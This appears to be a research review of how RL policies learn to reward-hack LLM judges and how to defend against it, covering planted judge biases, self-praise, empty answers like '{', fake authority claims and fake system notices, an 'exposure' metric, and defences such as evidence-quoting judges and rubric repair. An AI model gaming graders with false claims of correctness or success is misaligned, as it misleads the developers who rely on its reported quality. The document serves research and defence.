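A judge usually has several weaknesses, and a policy may exploit one without ever exploiting the others. Two experiments from 2026 were designed to explain which weakness a policy exploits and when. In one, researchers planted a weakness in the judge and measured how long the policy took to discover it. In the other, researchers used existing judges without modifying them and planted phrases in the policy's answers. Both experiments included text that praises an answer or declares it correct.

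### Paying a policy for self-praise

Wang, Hao and colleagues, who split a judge's score into quality, bias and noise, built a training environment called CHERRL in which they control the bias. One judge scores the answer against a rubric. Another looks only for a chosen habit, such as self-praise, and the policy gets a bonus if the answer shows it:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

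Here $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the rubric score, between 0 and 1, and $b$ is 1 if the answer shows the habit and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the bonus is $\alpha$, which was 0.5 in the main runs. "Unbiased" means only that the score contains no bonus; the rubric judge may still have biases of its own. Two of the researchers scored a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the rubric judge's by 0.095 on average.

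They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. The four habits were using certain words (such as "empower"), closing with a kind or reassuring phrase, following a fixed three-part format, and self-praise. For each habit, they did one run on VerInstruct (instruction-following tasks) and one on HealthBench (health questions).

To find when hacking began, they tracked the average gap between the biased and unbiased scores, which is $\alpha$ times the share of answers that earned the bonus. They also used text-matching rules to measure the share of high-scoring answers that contained the habit. They counted hacking as starting at the first step where both measures, smoothed over five steps, had reached their thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and chose the starting step that came up most often. The gap thresholds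 correspond to between 16% and 24% of answers earning the bonus, so the habit was already fairly common by that step.

An answer counted as high-scoring if its total reward was at least 0.99. An answer that got the bonus needed a rubric score of only 0.49 to reach that, so the habit was bound to look more common among high-scoring answers than it was overall. The gap doesn't have this problem because it covers all the answers.

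The table shows the six runs in which hacking appeared, along with the policies trained without a bonus. Test scores for the VerInstruct policies come from IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, and scores for the others come from HealthBench.

| Training data | Habit rewarded | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Later test score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
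| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | None | | | 33.3 |
| HealthBench | Reassuring tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | None | | | 47.4 |

The policy learned to praise itself on both datasets, but this took four to five times as long as learning to use the rewarded words. Training with a bonus for self-praise also did the most damage, leaving the policy well below the untrained model's scores of 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench.

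A general chatbot benchmark would not reliably have revealed the damage. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may give higher scores for some of the habits the policies had learned. However, the self-praising policy trained on HealthBench scored lower than its counterpart (8.5 against 10.6).

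### Why self-praise came late

Wang, Hao and colleagues explain the order by how often each habit appeared in good answers early in training. They counted an answer as successful if its rubric score was above 0.5, and calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(B \mid T)\,/\,\big(1-P(B \mid T)\big)}{P(B \mid \lnot T)\,/\,\big(1-P(B \mid \lnot T)\big)}$$

$B$ means that the answer shows the habit, and $T$ means that the answer is successful. A ratio of 1 means that the habit is equally common in successful and unsuccessful answers. For example, if 10% of unsuccessful answers contained self-praise, the ratio of 0.53 on VerInstruct would mean that about 5.6% of successful answers did.

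On this account, a habit that tends to appear in good answers spreads with them, because GRPO reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer. A habit found mostly in bad answers spreads only if the bonus outweighs their low rubric scores. This could explain why self-praise came last on both datasets. A closing boast may also lower the rubric score directly by breaking an instruction about length or format.

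Within each dataset, the habits appeared in the order of their odds ratios, but this pattern comes from only six runs. The ratio also combines answers from 60 steps of training. If the policy was getting better at its task while a habit was spreading for some other reason, later answers would be more likely both to be good and to show the habit, which would raise the ratio.

Further runs fit the explanation less well. The researchers repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and report that habits with lower odds ratios still took longer to emerge. But at both bonus sizes, the ratio in the first 30 steps was about 0.8 for the rewarded words on HealthBench and about 1.0 for the fixed format on VerInstruct. The policy should therefore have learned the format first, but it learned the words between steps 70 and 133 and the format between steps 262 and 316. The mismatch may be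 due to the settings' different tasks, but in that case the odds ratio can't predict when habits emerge across tasks.

The format may have appeared late because it was hard to produce. When told to show each habit, Qwen3-4B succeeded 66% of the time with the format and at least 95% of the time with the others. The format also spread slowly once it had appeared, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whereas the rewarded words on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps.

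Two of the eight runs, which rewarded a reassuring tone on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench, showed no hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest these habits were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover them in time. They don't report how often any of the habits appeared at the start, so rarity could also explain some of the differences in onset that they attribute to the odds ratio.

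Relative to the scoring scale, the bonus was also about 25 times the gain from the most effective sentence that Hwang and colleagues tested on real judges. A smaller bonus delayed the onset in both settings where the researchers varied it, but they didn't try one below 0.3 or vary the bonus for self-praise. The runs show that a small model will learn self-praise if the reward for it is large and consistent, but not that it would with an ordinary judge.

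### The weakness a judge shows most is not always the one a policy finds

In CHERRL, the policy faced a judge with one planted weakness at a time. An ordinary judge has many, and testing the judge alone may not reveal which one a policy will exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a small judge that compared its answers with the correct ones. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy's answers fell. The policy had mostly learned to submit either a single symbol such as "{" or a long string of random characters. In one case, the judge treated the bracket as part of a set containing the correct answer.

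Huang, Zeng and colleagues then wrote 13 kinds of empty answer and tested how often various judges accepted them. The judge from the failed run was most vulnerable to claims of authority, such as "Based on my training data, this is definitely correct", which it accepted 35.0% of the time. It accepted symbols 29.5% of the time and random characters 10.6%. The policy had found the last two weaknesses but not the judge's weakness to claims of authority.

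Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that the policy's own habits supply the missing information. For each kind of empty answer, which they call a pattern, they calculate exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of answers in a training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that consist of the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. Their product is the expected number of rewards for the pattern per step at the start of training.

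Each step in their runs had 256 answers. If the policy produces a pattern 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 61% of the time, the pattern earns $256 \times 0.02 \times 0.61 \approx 3.1$ rewards per step. A pattern that appears half as often but is accepted 90% of the time earns $256 \times 0.01 \times 0.90 \approx 2.3$. Training should therefore amplify the more common pattern first, even though the judge accepts the rarer one at a higher rate.

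### Planting phrases in the policy

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and its problems had whole-number answers. The judges again received the correct answer for comparison. Lyu and colleagues used the 13 patterns from the earlier study and added openers such as "Thought process:", which Zhao and colleagues had found in their collapsed run.

Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 patterns, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing about a quarter of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so every pattern was rare in one version and common in another.

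They then measured how often each version produced the patterns and how often each of seven judges accepted them. The judges ranged in size from a model with half a billion parameters, which was almost never fooled, to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Of the 36 main runs, 24 combined four judges with hard and easy problems, nine tested three more judges on hard problems, and three used a policy with no planted patterns. Each run lasted 300 steps.

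A pattern counted as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that fit the pattern and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. In all 12 runs where this happened, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of these runs, and the pattern that the policy produced most often was first in only two.

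A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether policies would exploit it. The judge from the failed run by Huang, Zeng and colleagues was more accurate than the model it was built from (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original model in only one.

The 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent runs would. In a more demanding test, Lyu and colleagues planted just two patterns in each policy, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs that exposure and one of its two factors ranked differently. They recorded their predictions before training. In the table of results, "analysis claim" stands for "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct", "proof claim" stands for "Correct. This can be proven by applying the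 following theorems", and "system notice" stands for a fake order to approve the answer.

| Judge | Exploited first | Exposure | Step | Other pattern | Exposure | Step |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Analysis claim | 3.33 | 60 | Proof claim | 1.35 | none |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Analysis claim | 3.37 | 50 | Proof claim | 0.89 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 4.33 | 40 | "Thought process:" | 1.46 | 50 |
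| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 4.55 | 40 | "Thought process:" | 1.24 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Proof claim | 3.23 | 60 | System notice | 1.43 | none |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Proof claim | 3.66 | 50 | System notice | 1.55 | none |

Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would win in all six runs. The judge accepted the losing pattern more often than the winning one in the first four runs, and the policy produced the losing pattern more often in the last two.

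Exposure also roughly predicted when a pattern would take hold. Across the main runs, the onset step was close to 280 divided by the exposure, so a pattern that earned 3.1 rewards per step would take hold at around step 90. The onsets in the table came earlier than this estimate but fell within the ranges the researchers had recorded in advance. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited within the 300 steps of the main runs.

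The same formula may explain why the policies without planted patterns stayed clean. Even if all 19 natural examples had belonged to one pattern and the judge had accepted every one, that pattern's exposure would have been below 0.03. At exposures that low, the fitted line puts the onset beyond step 10,000, though this is far outside the range of the data.

Rare patterns can still become common under other training settings. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Llama 3.2-1B wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using the word "Tuesday". The model used the word in only 0.16% of its stories before this training, but in 47.7% after 100 steps. The learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, was 100 times the one that Lyu and colleagues used. Their threshold of 1.92 therefore can't serve as a general safety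 limit.

### Why hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 cases of exploitation came from the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None came from the easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems.

GRPO's scoring helps to explain this, because the algorithm divides an answer's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly it reinforces the answer. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer has the advantage

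$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer's advantage is about 2.5. If it accepts six, each has an advantage of about 0.54. An empty claim that the judge accepts while rejecting every honest attempt therefore gets more than four times the reinforcement of one accepted along with five other answers.

A typical group was less extreme. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted on average 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. At those rates, an accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

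The comparison with honest attempts matters as well. GRPO favours a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. A claim that succeeds 61% of the time does far better than the average answer to a hard problem, but no better than the average answer to an easy one. Exposure leaves this out, and some patterns with high exposure never spread on easy problems. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the false-positive rate with a measure of how far it exceeded the average acceptance rate, they could better distinguish the patterns that were exploited from those that weren't. (The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.)

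Prime Intellect found that very easy tasks can also speed up hacking. The model wrote short texts under a list of constraints, such as a fixed number of sentences, and earned a hidden reward for using the word "silver". When it earned credit only for meeting every constraint, which it could hardly ever do, half of its texts contained the word after 38 steps. This took 47 steps when only the easiest constraint counted, and 77 steps when seven constraints each earned partial credit.

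The results differ because the rewards are structured differently. The word "silver" earned a reward on top of the one for the task, so once every text met the easy constraint, only the word could still raise the score. With the mathematics judges, an accepted claim earned the same single point as a correct answer. Rubric training falls somewhere in between, because a compliance claim can add credit to an answer that meets some of the criteria but can't raise a score that is already full.

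The order of the problems can also affect hacking. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs in which models learned to write code and could cheat on the tests. Moving from easy problems to hard ones led to earlier hacking than many other orders, perhaps because correct solutions became rare late in training, leaving little to compete with the cheating. Orders chosen using a simulator delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard orders.

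Deng and colleagues also found that cheating sometimes took longer to become the dominant strategy in a model that cheated more often at the start. This is consistent with the results on exposure, which rank patterns competing within the same run. Exposure alone isn't enough to compare runs with different models, problems or learning rates. Increasing the number of answers per prompt tended to make hacking happen earlier, as expected from the $N$ in the formula.

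Difficulty may encourage cheating even without training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text-based games and found that most cheated more as the games got harder. The models weren't learning during these tests, so GRPO's advantage can't explain the increase.

### When another pattern takes over

Exposure predicts only the first pattern that a policy exploits. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern spread later and had replaced the first by step 300. In one of these runs, the policy started with the analysis claim, which the judge accepted 61% of the time. It began using the proof claim, which the judge accepted 90% of the time, 20 steps later.

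Early in that run, the judge accepted little more than a fifth of the policy's answers. Answers with either claim were accepted more often than that, so both claims were reinforced, and the more common one was rewarded more often. Once the analysis claim appeared in most of each group's answers, the average acceptance rate rose towards 61%. A pattern now had to be accepted more often than that to become more common, and the proof claim was. In the other run with the same pair, the proof claim had disappeared from the policy's answers by then, so GRPO could not reinforce it and the analysis claim stayed.

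A developer who reads only the answers from the end of a run may misjudge how the hacking began, because the most common claim in those answers could have replaced an earlier habit that the judge accepted less often.

Blocking one pattern can also lead the policy to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected a chosen pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern that had won in the original run. A different pattern took over each time, and the onset came only 10 and 20 steps later. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the same pattern won as before.

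### Patterns that resemble an argument

Three of the 14 patterns (symbols, random characters and openers such as "Thought process:") don't claim anything. The other 11 declare the answer correct, imitate the judge's verdict or tell the judge what to decide. The proof claim and the analysis claim are most similar to the compliance claims that appeared in rubric training. "True" and "C'est correct" simply claim that the answer is correct. The fake system notice resembles the rule that the Llama policy invented to justify its refusals.

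Nothing in GRPO favours symbols over arguments. The policies learned the analysis claim and the proof claim within 60 steps, about as quickly as others learned "{". But the runs with two planted patterns paired either two arguments or two meaningless openings, so they don't directly compare arguments with meaningless text. Huang, Zeng and colleagues wrote the argument-like patterns themselves, and when they trained a policy without planting anything, it mostly found symbols and random characters.

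The newest judges in the study by Lyu and colleagues almost never accepted these claims. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems, but the fake system notice on only 0.6% and the other claims hardly ever. Qwen3.8-27B, which the researchers tested but didn't use in training, accepted "True" on 0.4% of problems and no other claim. When a judge never accepts a pattern, its exposure is zero however often the policy produces it. Both judges were given the correct answer, though. A judge of medical advice usually isn't, and it may be more likely to accept a claim of completeness.

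In these experiments, the claim also replaced the answer. The researchers counted a response as one of the 14 patterns only if it contained no final answer and no real working. When a response put a final answer in the required box, the judge saw only the box's contents, so any claim outside it had no effect. The compliance claims in rubric training and the imitated verdicts at DeepMind mostly accompanied an attempt at the task, and the judges in those cases read the whole text.

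Such claims also seem to be much more common in ordinary writing than in short mathematics answers. About 1.2% of the untrained policy's answers in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* contained a compliance statement, whereas all 14 patterns together made up about 0.01% of the untrained mathematics policy's answers. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first includes any answer with a compliance statement and the second includes only answers that consist almost entirely of one of the patterns. Still, around 1% is similar to the frequency the researchers had to plant. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers may have had the same effect as planting in the runs where policies seemed to inherit their claims.

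The evidence comes from small models, mostly from one family. Wang, Hao and colleagues used a policy with 4 billion parameters, and Lyu and colleagues used one with 1.5 billion, both from the Qwen family. The family may matter, because EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that it was harder than expected to get models to hack coding tasks through reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that Qwen3 models don't readily extend a hack from one problem to others, and their fine-tuning experiments showed that OpenAI's gpt-oss models generalize hacks this way much more easily. Larger policies may also find ways to mislead a judge that none of the 14 patterns covers.

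Each experiment also supplied one of the two factors in exposure artificially. CHERRL's policy learned to praise itself without planted examples, but only with a guaranteed bonus. The mathematics judges made real mistakes, but the policy needed planted phrases to exploit them. To calculate exposure for a compliance claim in ordinary rubric training, researchers would need to know how often the starting policy makes the claim and how much credit the judge gives it. Neither of the rubric-training studies that counted compliance claims reports both figures.

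## Defences: changing the judge, the rubric or the training data

A policy learns to claim success if it sometimes makes the claim and the judge rewards it, so a defence can target either condition. Developers can make the judge harder to persuade, penalise attempts to persuade it, or train the policy so that it rarely makes such claims. Researchers have tried each approach, but seldom on grader-directed text. Wang, Shi and colleagues regraded answers that contained compliance claims. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) penalised self-assessment during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested its grader on bluffs that other models had written for the purpose. The evidence for the remaining defences concerns reward hacking in general, and a method that discourages padding may not discourage claims of success.

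### Asking the judge for evidence

The simplest defence is to add a sentence to the judge's instructions, but this has a poor record. In the Meta and Yale study, neither adding a warning to the prompt nor revising it several times stopped the reference judge from accepting the invented rule. DeepMind instructed its judge to ignore persuasive language, but the policy still learned to hack it, even when the judge compared two solutions or the policy had to write in numbered steps.

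After the HotpotQA run in which the policy learned to add headings and invented context, Su switched to a five-line grading prompt, and the hacking did not return. But this wasn't a controlled comparison of the two prompts, and only one of the original 16 runs had gone wrong, so a few clean runs afterwards could easily be luck.

A judge told to distrust claims must still decide what counts as support, so Wang, Shi and colleagues made it quote evidence from the answer. Their version for GPT-4o-mini numbers the answer's lines and requires two decisions on each criterion: whether an ordinary grader would mark it as met, and whether the answer still supports it once the judge ignores text aimed at the grader. The judge also copies out one or two supporting passages, and a script checks that each appears word for word in the line the judge cited, including capitals and punctuation. The instructions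 tell the judge to treat the whole answer as untrusted and obey nothing in it, a sensible precaution against fake system notices and invented rules.

The script itself contributed little when Qwen3-32B regraded the fine-tuned policy's answers. Requiring a quotation may still have helped, because a judge that has to find a derivation is more likely to detect that it is missing.

Wang, Shi and colleagues used this grading only to check answers, never as a training reward, so nobody knows how a policy would adapt to it. The instructions leave some gaps. They let the judge omit the quotation when a criterion concerns the answer as a whole, such as clear organisation. They also forbid the judge to treat hallucinations as shortcuts, so a confident sentence with an invented figure would be an acceptable quotation. That might still be progress, since a reader can check a wrong figure but has nothing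 to check in "the derivation is presented".

The token limit is another obstacle. During training, Qwen3-32B could write at most 512 tokens per verdict. The science rubrics average about 27 criteria, according to *Rubric Dropout*, so each criterion gets about 19 tokens, barely enough for a short quotation.

### Penalising self-assessment

A judge can also deduct credit when a response praises itself. He et al. trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions and found that the model added sentences such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. They then added two criteria to every rubric. One requires "a clean response without any weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the other checks that "the last sentence of the response is not cut off".

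These criteria had unusual force because an answer earned 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a single boast could reduce the reward to 0. If the reward had been the share of criteria met, a boast that failed one criterion but won undeserved credit on two others would have raised the reward. But the formula also increased the gain from a claim that the judge wrongly accepted, which could raise the reward from 0 to 1 if the answer met every other criterion.

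An appendix shows the effect of the extra criteria on a kindergarten teacher's request for up to five jokes about the numbers 1 to 10, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. Without the extra criteria, the policy announced jokes "that meet your requirements", noted after each joke which requirements it met, and claimed at the end that the whole set met them. It then revised one joke, printed the set again, and kept repeating itself until the answer broke off. With the extra criteria, it wrote five jokes and stopped.

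The clean answer is far more pleasant to read, but it doesn't follow the instructions any better. All five of its jokes involve fruit or vegetables, compared with four of the five in the answer with commentary. He et al. write that the criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they don't report how many self-assessments appeared with and without the criteria.

They also improved the judge by training a copy of Llama 4 Maverick on human graders' verdicts. Its agreement with people, measured by the F1 score (where 1 is perfect), rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. Another example compares policies trained with the original and improved judges, and here too the defence removed the visible argument more clearly than it improved the work. The user asked for an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation marks. The policy trained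 with the original judge used 14, stated that it had used five, and then repeatedly rewrote the invitation. The policy trained with the improved judge wrote one invitation with no commentary, but used ten exclamation marks.

Moonshot AI built similar prohibitions into the rubrics for its Kimi K2 model. According to its 2025 technical report, an answer must not open by complimenting the user or the question, and must not explain why it is good or how it fulfils the request. The company acknowledges that the rules against self-assessment also discourage honest expressions of doubt, and so may favour answers that sound confident.

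A policy could adapt to rules against self-evaluation by making its claims shorter or less obvious. *AdvancedIF* targets "very verbose" self-evaluation, which may not cover a four-word claim such as "that meet your requirements". When Lyu and colleagues blocked a winning pattern, a different one soon replaced it.

Fixed prohibitions may also lose their effect as training continues. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with two generic criteria against hacking and measured its win rate against GPT-4.1. With ordinary rubrics, the win rate peaked around step 100 and then declined. With the generic criteria, it was steadier but started to fall after about step 220. Li and colleagues attribute the later decline to new forms of hacking that the fixed criteria didn't cover.

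### Showing the judge less

A judge that knows the right answer may credit a response with giving that answer even when it doesn't. Hiding the question from Zhao and colleagues' judge, for example, stopped it from accepting empty openers as answers to school mathematics problems.

Yu and colleagues, at Huawei, applied a similar idea to questions about images. When a criterion has a definite value, such as a price or a time, a language model copies out the response's value and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model is given neither the image nor the correct value. A sentence like "the derivation confirms the correct result" contains no value to copy, so it receives no credit. For criteria that need interpretation, a judge compares the response with a written reference, again without the image.

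To test this, Yu and colleagues assembled 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 faulty ones. The faulty set included 250 adversarial responses based on tactics they had found by searching for the grader's weaknesses. One was a response to a question about which of six books was cheapest. It surrounded the listed prices with integrals and limits and ended with a claim that the algebra confirmed which book was cheapest, but it never named one. The copying model found no value to report, while a judge without the program gave the response full credit.

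The table shows how often the grader wrongly gave credit, by type of faulty response.

| Grading set-up | No final answer | Irrelevant | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Image and correct values hidden | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Correct values visible | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| Judge instead of a program | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

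All four set-ups were between 94.6% and 95.3% accurate on ordinary responses, so a standard accuracy test would have shown no reason to hide anything. The improvements on faulty responses are modest, and a policy that learned the adversarial tactics would still gain reward by using them.

Other models wrote the responses, however, so no policy learned these tactics in training. Policies trained with the full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher, averaged over 15 benchmarks, than policies rewarded only for a correct final answer. The full method also changes the rubric and the reward formula, so this comparison doesn't show how much the hiding contributed.

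The method works best when answers contain values that a program can compare. In the data that Yu and colleagues used to train their grader, 61% of the criteria involved such values. The share is probably much lower for medical advice, where a criterion might require an explanation of why a symptom is urgent. A judge would still have to read that explanation and could be misled by a claim that the answer included it.

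### Rewarding a different part of the rubric each time

*Rubric Dropout* varies the rubric and keeps the same judge. Each time a question comes up in training, the software randomly removes some of its criteria, usually 30% to 50%, and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all the answers in a group on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The aim is to stop the policy from relying on a criterion such as "well organised", which it may have learned to satisfy by using the same template for every answer. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

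The researchers tested it on Qwen3 models of three sizes, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger judge. The table compares results for the full rubric and for 50% dropout over steps 400 to 600. The gap is the training judge's score minus the stronger judge's, in percentage points.

| Model and subject | Stronger judge, full rubric | Stronger judge, dropout | Gap, full rubric | Gap, dropout |
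|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2% | 30.1% | 40.3 | 38.4 |
| 8B, science | 50.4% | 57.4% | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2% | 26.2% | 46.9 | 44.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6% | 43.7% | 46.6 | 43.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3% | 16.3% | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4% | 37.8% | 48.1 | 43.9 |

Dropout narrowed the gap in five of the six cases but never came close to eliminating it. It also slowed the decline in quality but did not stop it. For the largest model on science, the score from the stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with dropout.

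Every figure comes from a single run except the dropout result for the 4-billion-parameter model on medicine. A second dropout run there scored 23.1%, no better than the full rubric, so the three-point gain in the table disappeared. The seven-point gain on science is more convincing, but nobody has repeated it.

A refinement called block dropout removes similar criteria together. When half of the criteria are removed independently, two that express the same requirement both disappear only about a quarter of the time, so at least one usually remains to reward the same trick. Block dropout raised the stronger judge's score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain was measured against the weaker of the two runs on medicine, and the better run scored slightly higher than block dropout.

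A method called POW3R takes the opposite approach, giving extra weight to criteria on which a group's answers differ. The stronger judge scored its policy at 27.0% on medicine, lower than the 28.2% for the ordinary rubric. The researchers suggest that POW3R concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

The mathematics of dropout suggests that it would be weak against a broad compliance claim. Suppose the software drops each criterion with probability $f$. Criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $\delta_k$ is the answer's verdict on it minus the group's average. Before GRPO standardises the scores, the answer's lead over its group has

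$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\,\delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Dropout shrinks the mean of every answer's lead by the same factor, which standardisation largely cancels. It therefore mainly adds noise, which is greatest relative to the mean when the lead depends on one criterion. If half the criteria are dropped, the standard deviation of the lead equals its mean for a trick that wins a single criterion, but is only about a third of the mean for a claim that wins ten equally weighted criteria. A sentence like "this response meets all the criteria" can win credit on whichever criteria remain, so dropout would affect it much as it would a real improvement on every criterion.

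No published experiment seems to have tested this. *Rubric Dropout* describes the answers from late in training with the full rubric as mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, but it doesn't count compliance claims.

### Repairing the rubric

Some undeserved rewards come from gaps in the rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for these gaps before training. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and a separate model confirms that the defect is serious. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model approves the change. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the original rubric gave full marks to an answer that named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia, and the revised rubric also checked the location.

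Yang and colleagues tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best alternative method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible weaknesses instead of writing out a bad answer.

Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, all graded by GPT-4.1. They also ranked first on every score adjusted for length or style. Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, but they don't report looking for text aimed at the grader.

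This approach depends on the attacking model finding the same weaknesses that the policy will later find. Lyu and colleagues showed that the policy's own habits largely determine which weakness it exploits first, and the attacking model has no information about those habits. A better rubric also can't fix a judge that accepts claims without checking for the content they describe.

Li and colleagues' method, CARE, repairs rubrics during training, using the policy's own answers. At each step, it compares the highest-scoring answer to each question with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If its judge finds that the policy's answer earned credit illegitimately, CARE rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition, and any later answer that breaks the prohibition scores zero. Otherwise, CARE turns the most important difference in quality between the two answers into a sharper criterion. In one case,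 a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast and the policy returned Python code, which satisfied a criterion requiring "a script". CARE then required the script to be for a broadcast.

The policy's win rate against the GPT-4.1 references rose from 24.0% at step 100 to 45.0% at step 300 in each of three repeated runs. CARE increased the time per training step by 41%.

In experiments with only the repair half of CARE, the results depended heavily on correct detection. The policy scored 82.9 on InfoBench, a test of instruction following, when the judge had reference answers, but 77.4 when it didn't. Ordinary rubric training scored 81.2. Two frontier models both agreed with 95.2% of the judge's decisions about hacking when it had the references, but with only 65.3% when it didn't. A zero score is a severe penalty, and applying it to answers wrongly flagged as hacking can be worse than having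 no defence. When Li and colleagues kept the references but averaged the prohibitions into the score, the policy reached only 80.8.

CARE's schedule suits problems confined to one question better than problems shared by many. A repair applies to one question and takes effect when training returns to that question, about 94 steps later, so a 300-step run allows roughly two rounds of repair per question. That can fix an ambiguous word like "script", which affects only one request. But a compliance claim could work on thousands of questions, and CARE would have to discover it separately for each. Putting the same prohibition in every rubric, as in *AdvancedIF*, seems better suited to that problem.

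### Changing what the policy learns from

If training uses no judge, the policy can't earn a better grade by making false claims. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes one answer without seeing the rubric. A frozen copy of the original model, acting as the teacher, reads the rubric and that answer, and training moves the policy's probabilities for each word towards the teacher's. This resembles the distillation used by Wang, Shi and colleagues, but the teacher is no larger than the policy and no reinforcement learning follows.

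Across four models, this method raised the rubric scores GPT-5.4 gave by an average of 6.1 points on medicine and 4.9 on science. GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge raised them by 5.9 and 4.5. Rezaei and colleagues treat the results as a tie. Their method avoided about a million calls to the judge in medical training alone. GRPO did better in some cases when they gave it a stronger judge.

Even without a judge, the copy might itself claim to comply with the rubric. It is instructed to satisfy the rubric without mentioning it, but Rezaei and colleagues warn that its reasoning may still refer to the criteria. They excluded the reasoning sections from training, which improved scores by 2 to 4 points. Their main results measure only how well the answers satisfy the rubric, so they don't show whether the policy makes fewer claims about itself.

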